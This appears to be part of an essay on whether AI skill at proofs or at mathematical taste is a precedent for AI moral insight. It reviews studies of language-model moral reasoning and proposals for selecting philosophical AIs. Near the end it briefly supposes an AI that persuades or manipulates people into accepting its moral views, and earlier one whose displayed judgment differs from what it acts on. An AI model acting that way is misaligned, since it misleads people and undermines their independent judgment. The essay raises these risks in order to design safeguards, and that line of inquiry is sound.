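1. An achievement is a precedent for moral insight to the extent that it overcomes the same obstacle.
2. The obstacle to moral insight is that no agreed procedure shows whether a moral judgment is right.
3. AI systems that prove hard theorems rely on such a procedure, because people or software can check a proof.
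4. An AI system with good mathematical taste would do without one.

If all four are true, good taste is a better precedent than hard proofs.

The first premise is reasonable. Skill at chess is poor evidence that a robot could fold laundry, because chess doesn't involve handling cloth.

Several writers on AI and philosophy accept something like the second. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, calls the lack of verification the biggest part of the challenge. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, thinks philosophy has no clear standard for telling success from failure, and that this is the main obstacle to automating it.

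But non-naturalists also have to explain how anyone could know moral facts at all. Proof seems the better precedent here, because knowledge of numbers raises the same puzzle, and AI systems have still discovered truths about them. However, people chose the axioms from which those proofs start. Moral arguments can also be checked for validity. If it is wrong to cause great suffering for a trivial benefit, and factory farming does that, then factory farming is wrong. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but people who disagree about factory farming disagree about the premises. AI's success with hard proofs is therefore evidence that it can work out what follows from a moral principle, but much weaker evidence that it can find the right principle.

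The third premise is true of the finished proof. While searching for a proof, an AI has to choose steps before it knows whether they will help, but it can learn from seeing which attempts succeed.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an AI might acquire taste by proving theorems, as Gowers's view suggests. Its taste would then depend indirectly on a checker. This would weaken the contrast with proof, but it would also show that a skill learned from checkable problems can extend to judgments that nobody can check. An AI would need to extend its skills in a similar way to reach moral insight.

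### Tracking and imitation

An AI could also learn taste by copying mathematicians. A judge tracks a fact if its verdicts depend on that fact, and imitates other judges if its verdicts depend only on what they say. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would sometimes say that 8 divided by ½ is less than 8, although the result is 16.

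An imitator can still be accurate. A student who copies from the best pupil in the class will get most answers right, because that pupil's answers depend on the facts. But the copier can't correct the pupil's mistakes, or answer questions when the pupil is absent.

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, was designed to imitate its trainer's judgments. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, an ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, against four duties. The program then worked out a rule that fitted all the judgments. It needed a definite answer for every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its trainer would advise.

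The published tests of mathematical taste have a similar weakness, because they score a judge by how well it agrees with people, and a judge can do well by imitating them. If mathematical taste is partly fitted to human minds, as Venkatesh argues, then even an AI that predicted mathematicians' reactions to new theorems might have learned only about mathematicians.

### Comparing three kinds of evidence

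We can use Bayes' theorem, with invented numbers, to show how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent probability that an AI has mathematical insight, meaning that its judgments of value track something beyond current opinion. The odds are 1 to 9. To update the odds after an observation, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the AI has insight divided by the probability of the observation if it doesn't.

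In the first case, the AI proves a hard theorem. The probability of this might be 90 per cent if the AI has insight and 60 per cent if it doesn't, since wide reading, computing power and a checker can make up for much of the missing insight. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability of insight rises to 14 per cent.

The AI might instead agree with experts about which recent theorems matter. The probability of this might be 90 per cent if the AI has insight and 80 per cent if it doesn't, because a good imitator would agree almost as often.

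For the last kind of evidence, researchers collect new concepts that experts consider unpromising, ask the AI to choose the five best, and seal its choices for twenty years. Suppose 10 per cent of such concepts turn out to be fruitful, and an AI without insight chooses fruitful ones at that same rate, while an AI with insight does so half the time. The probability that at least three of the five turn out to be fruitful is then 50 per cent with insight and 0.86 per cent without.

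| Observation | Probability with insight | Probability without insight | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability of insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard proof | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Disagreement, later vindicated | 50% | 0.86% | 58 | 87% |

The AI's disagreements with experts carry the most weight when the AI proves right. The experts rejected all the concepts, so the AI couldn't have picked the successful ones by copying their opinions. The result depends on the assumptions. If 20 per cent of rejected concepts turned out to be fruitful, the updated probability would be 49 per cent. The researchers would also have to name the AI in advance. If they tested 100 systems without insight and reported only the best, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one had three successes.

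So whether the argument for taste works depends on how the AI shows its taste. With these numbers, agreement with experts is slightly weaker evidence than a hard proof.

The table also covers only mathematical insight. Suppose an AI with mathematical insight has a 30 per cent chance of moral insight, and an AI without it has a 10 per cent chance. The probability of moral insight starts at 12 per cent. It rises to 13 per cent after the hard proof and 27 per cent after the vindicated disagreement. If the two kinds of insight were unrelated, neither observation would change that probability. Much of the debate about AI and philosophy concerns how closely such abilities are related.

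### From checkable questions to philosophical ones

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for optimism is that people can do some good philosophy even though evolution never rewarded anyone for it. Arguably the most promising plan, according to the essay, comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly advanced AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. The developers would see which AI did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask it the questions whose answers nobody can check.

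Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the obvious objection that good reasoning may be different in ethics. Physicists have done well by preferring simple theories. An AI that learned this habit might favour a moral theory with a single principle, such as that we should always maximise happiness. But philosophers disagree about whether morality is that simple, and success in physics doesn't settle the question. Reaching the right moral view might also depend on starting with the right intuitions. An AI that started with the wrong ones could reason its way to a consistent but mistaken view.

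In the comments on Forethought's website, a reader suggested adjusting for such differences by asking whether the AI's methods seem plausible in themselves, whatever their record elsewhere. A reply proposed also testing the AIs on philosophical questions that people already answer with confidence. This test would catch an AI that approved of torture for fun, but it would do little to show which of several decent moral theories was right, and it would favour an AI that imitated people's answers.

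Mathematical taste could be a better test of Shulman's plan than proof. Developers could choose the AI that was best at proofs and forecasts, then have it judge which new concepts would be fruitful. If it judged no better than AIs that had scored lower, that would be a reason to doubt that skill at checkable questions extends to other questions. If it judged much better, the plan would have passed one test outside the areas used to select the AI, though ethics might still be different.

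Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers share their conclusions. The best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The plan requires people to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and another reader doubted that they can. Even if they can, the best Kantian and the best utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. (Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on total well-being, while Kantians think some actions are wrong even when they would do more good.) Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for points on which different AIs agree. But AIs that have learned from the same human writing aren't independent, so they could agree because they are all imitating it.

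In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity) distinguishes being able to do philosophy in a way people would endorse on reflection from being disposed to do it that way. He expects advanced AI to acquire the ability eventually, so he thinks the disposition should be the bigger concern. If he is right, even an ideal precedent would address only the ability, which is the easier half of the problem. For example, an AI might show excellent taste when mathematicians asked for its opinion but ignore that taste when it chose its own problems.

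Carlsmith also suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral ideas to new cases, such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Teaching an AI to do ethics may then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it science. Forecasters can practise on short-term questions and see how they did, but philosophers never get that kind of feedback on ethics. Even when they see that a consensus has formed, they can't observe whether it is right.

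On this view, mathematical taste would be a closer parallel to ethics than proof is, because an AI would have to learn the habits of a particular kind of mind for both taste and ethics. This reason is not part of the original argument.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, thinks people should study metaphilosophy, or what good philosophy consists of, before they rely on AI to do philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he complains that almost nobody works on this or on making sure that AI will be philosophically competent. A reader replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The reader also said that there may be no right way to do philosophy, and Wei Dai accepted that this was possible.

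Mathematics is an exception to the first point, since some proofs run to hundreds of pages of abstract reasoning, but mathematicians can check each step. Judgments of fruitfulness are a more useful comparison, because they get feedback from reality, though often decades late. It isn't clear that moral judgments get even this delayed feedback.

Ruthenis offers one possible standard. He thinks that philosophical reasoning mainly consists of finding concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, and that good concepts keep working in new cases. Phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, did not keep working. Metals get heavier when they burn, so phlogiston had to have negative weight in metals but positive weight in some other materials. If Ruthenis is right, choosing good definitions in mathematics is practice for philosophy. However,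 chemists could test phlogiston by weighing the metal, and a moral concept such as dignity makes no prediction that can be tested that way.

### What studies of AI moral judgment measure

Many of the best-known studies measure what people think of an AI's moral advice. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, though no more nuanced. Scientific American quoted the preprint's claim that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that people should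 be skeptical of such findings.

One reason for caution is that writing style may affect how people rate moral judgments. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with others by people, and rated the model's more highly. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes this to how the model wrote.

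Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove this advantage by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to match. They also recruited better-qualified judges, including clergy and academics who work on ethics. People rated the two sources of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing the source, they chose the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few experts to rule out an even split.

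In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 per cent preferred human advice before seeing any. The figure was 53.2 per cent among people who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, and 46.3 per cent among those who saw the advice without sources. Reputation had a similar effect on pure mathematicians' ratings of Kelly's proof.

Even if researchers removed every effect of style and reputation, perceived quality would not be the same as insight, because readers may share a moral mistake with the adviser. In 1688, many educated Europeans would probably have found a polished defence of slavery more persuasive than the Germantown petition. If an AI had a moral insight that its readers lacked, they might well rate its answer poorly. These findings also point to a risk in the escalating ladder, where a preference for fluent writing could pass from each generation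 of graders to the next.

Another approach is to compare an AI's answers with people's. The review *Position* (2026) concludes that existing benchmarks mostly test whether models reproduce the distribution of human values. Such tests directly reward a model for imitating people.

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure the skills used to reach a moral verdict. They gave six language models 12 published dilemmas and asked them to identify what mattered morally, weigh it, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people compared the answers with those of members of the public. The models did at least as well as the public on every task. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that left out morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. On these, three of the models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered morally.

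The gap was modest even for the weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the figures imply that judges would prefer the human answer about 59 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The new stories were also unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data, whereas the old ones might have been. More awkwardly, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Either philosophers have no special skill at these tasks, or untrained judges can't recognise it. If the judges can't recognise it, the method won't detect superior moral insight in an AI either.

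Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. The strongest models' answers had earned only about 60 to 75 per cent of the marks. When Zhu and Lazar asked three of the strongest models to write such lists, the lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After AI models rewrote those points, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

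This is good evidence that the original scores understated the models' knowledge. But four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent of the points, so the list-writing task barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. A long list is also likely to include any particular point. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

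In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues called this the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains it, a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues also raised the problem that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If it argues as a Kantian in one conversation and a utilitarian in the next, it isn't clear which answer researchers should count as its judgment.

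Researchers can look for some failures to track moral facts without knowing the right answers. A moral verdict should respond to relevant changes in a case but not to irrelevant ones. According to Zhu and Lazar, one study found that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some justified their choices with more advanced moral principles than the choices reflected. A model that fails such tests is probably not tracking moral facts, but one that passes might still be consistently wrong, as a committed slaveholder can be.

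Changes between versions of a model are just as hard to interpret. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Readers may see this as a correction or as drift, depending on whether they accept utilitarianism. One question in the paper is whether models that are better at logic give more utilitarian advice because personal rights are harder to put into a formula. If so, Shulman's plan could select for a moral bias while appearing to select for good reasoning.

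None of these studies tested whether an AI could disagree with experts about a moral question and later turn out to be right. Evidence of that kind counted most in the calculation, but it would be hard to get because people would first have to agree on what would show that a moral judgment was right.

### What success would mean to realists and anti-realists

Suppose an AI passed the test in mathematics, and most of the rejected concepts it chose proved fruitful. How encouraging this would be depends on what moral insight is.

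An AI with good mathematical taste would show a non-naturalist that an AI can judge well before anyone can check its answers. But mathematicians' later work provides evidence of whether an idea was fruitful, while non-natural moral facts may have no observable effects. A non-naturalist might therefore reasonably value hard proofs more, as evidence that machines can reach truths about things outside the natural world. An AI that was good at choosing new axioms for set theory would be a better precedent than either taste or proof, because it would be judging starting points that can't be proved. That precedent would still be contested, since a fruitful axiom might be false unless something like Maddy's Thin Realism is correct. Street's argument would also apply to an AI that learned its moral intuitions from human writing, because it would inherit whatever distortions evolution introduced into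 ours.

The mathematical result is more relevant for a naturalist who thinks moral facts concern what makes lives go well. Predicting that a concept will be fruitful resembles predicting that a reform will improve people's lives, and the evidence for both comes later. But this naturalist could also test the AI's social forecasts directly. A good record of predicting how reforms affect people's health and happiness would be a closer precedent than mathematical taste, though someone would still have to decide how much each effect mattered.

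Anti-realists who think moral truth depends on what people would value after full reflection have less reason to worry that taste is fitted to human minds, because on their view moral insight depends largely on knowledge of people. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make the task easier for AI, because one can check what people would care about in other circumstances. However, an AI that copied people's present opinions would still fall short, since those opinions might not survive reflection. Different people might also reach different conclusions after reflecting, and Carlsmith would then ask whose reflection the AI should follow. Anti-realists who think all moral claims are false would not expect moral insight from anyone, but an AI could still correct the factual mistakes behind people's moral views.

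For anti-realists of the first kind, the AI's judgment could be vindicated if people who first rejected it accepted it after thinking it over. But the AI might have talked them into it. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to be far better than people at predicting and controlling how others respond to what it says, and he thinks philosophers poorly understand where persuasion becomes manipulation. Researchers would therefore need to seal the AI's moral judgments, as in the mathematical test, and see whether people who had never heard its arguments reached the same judgments.
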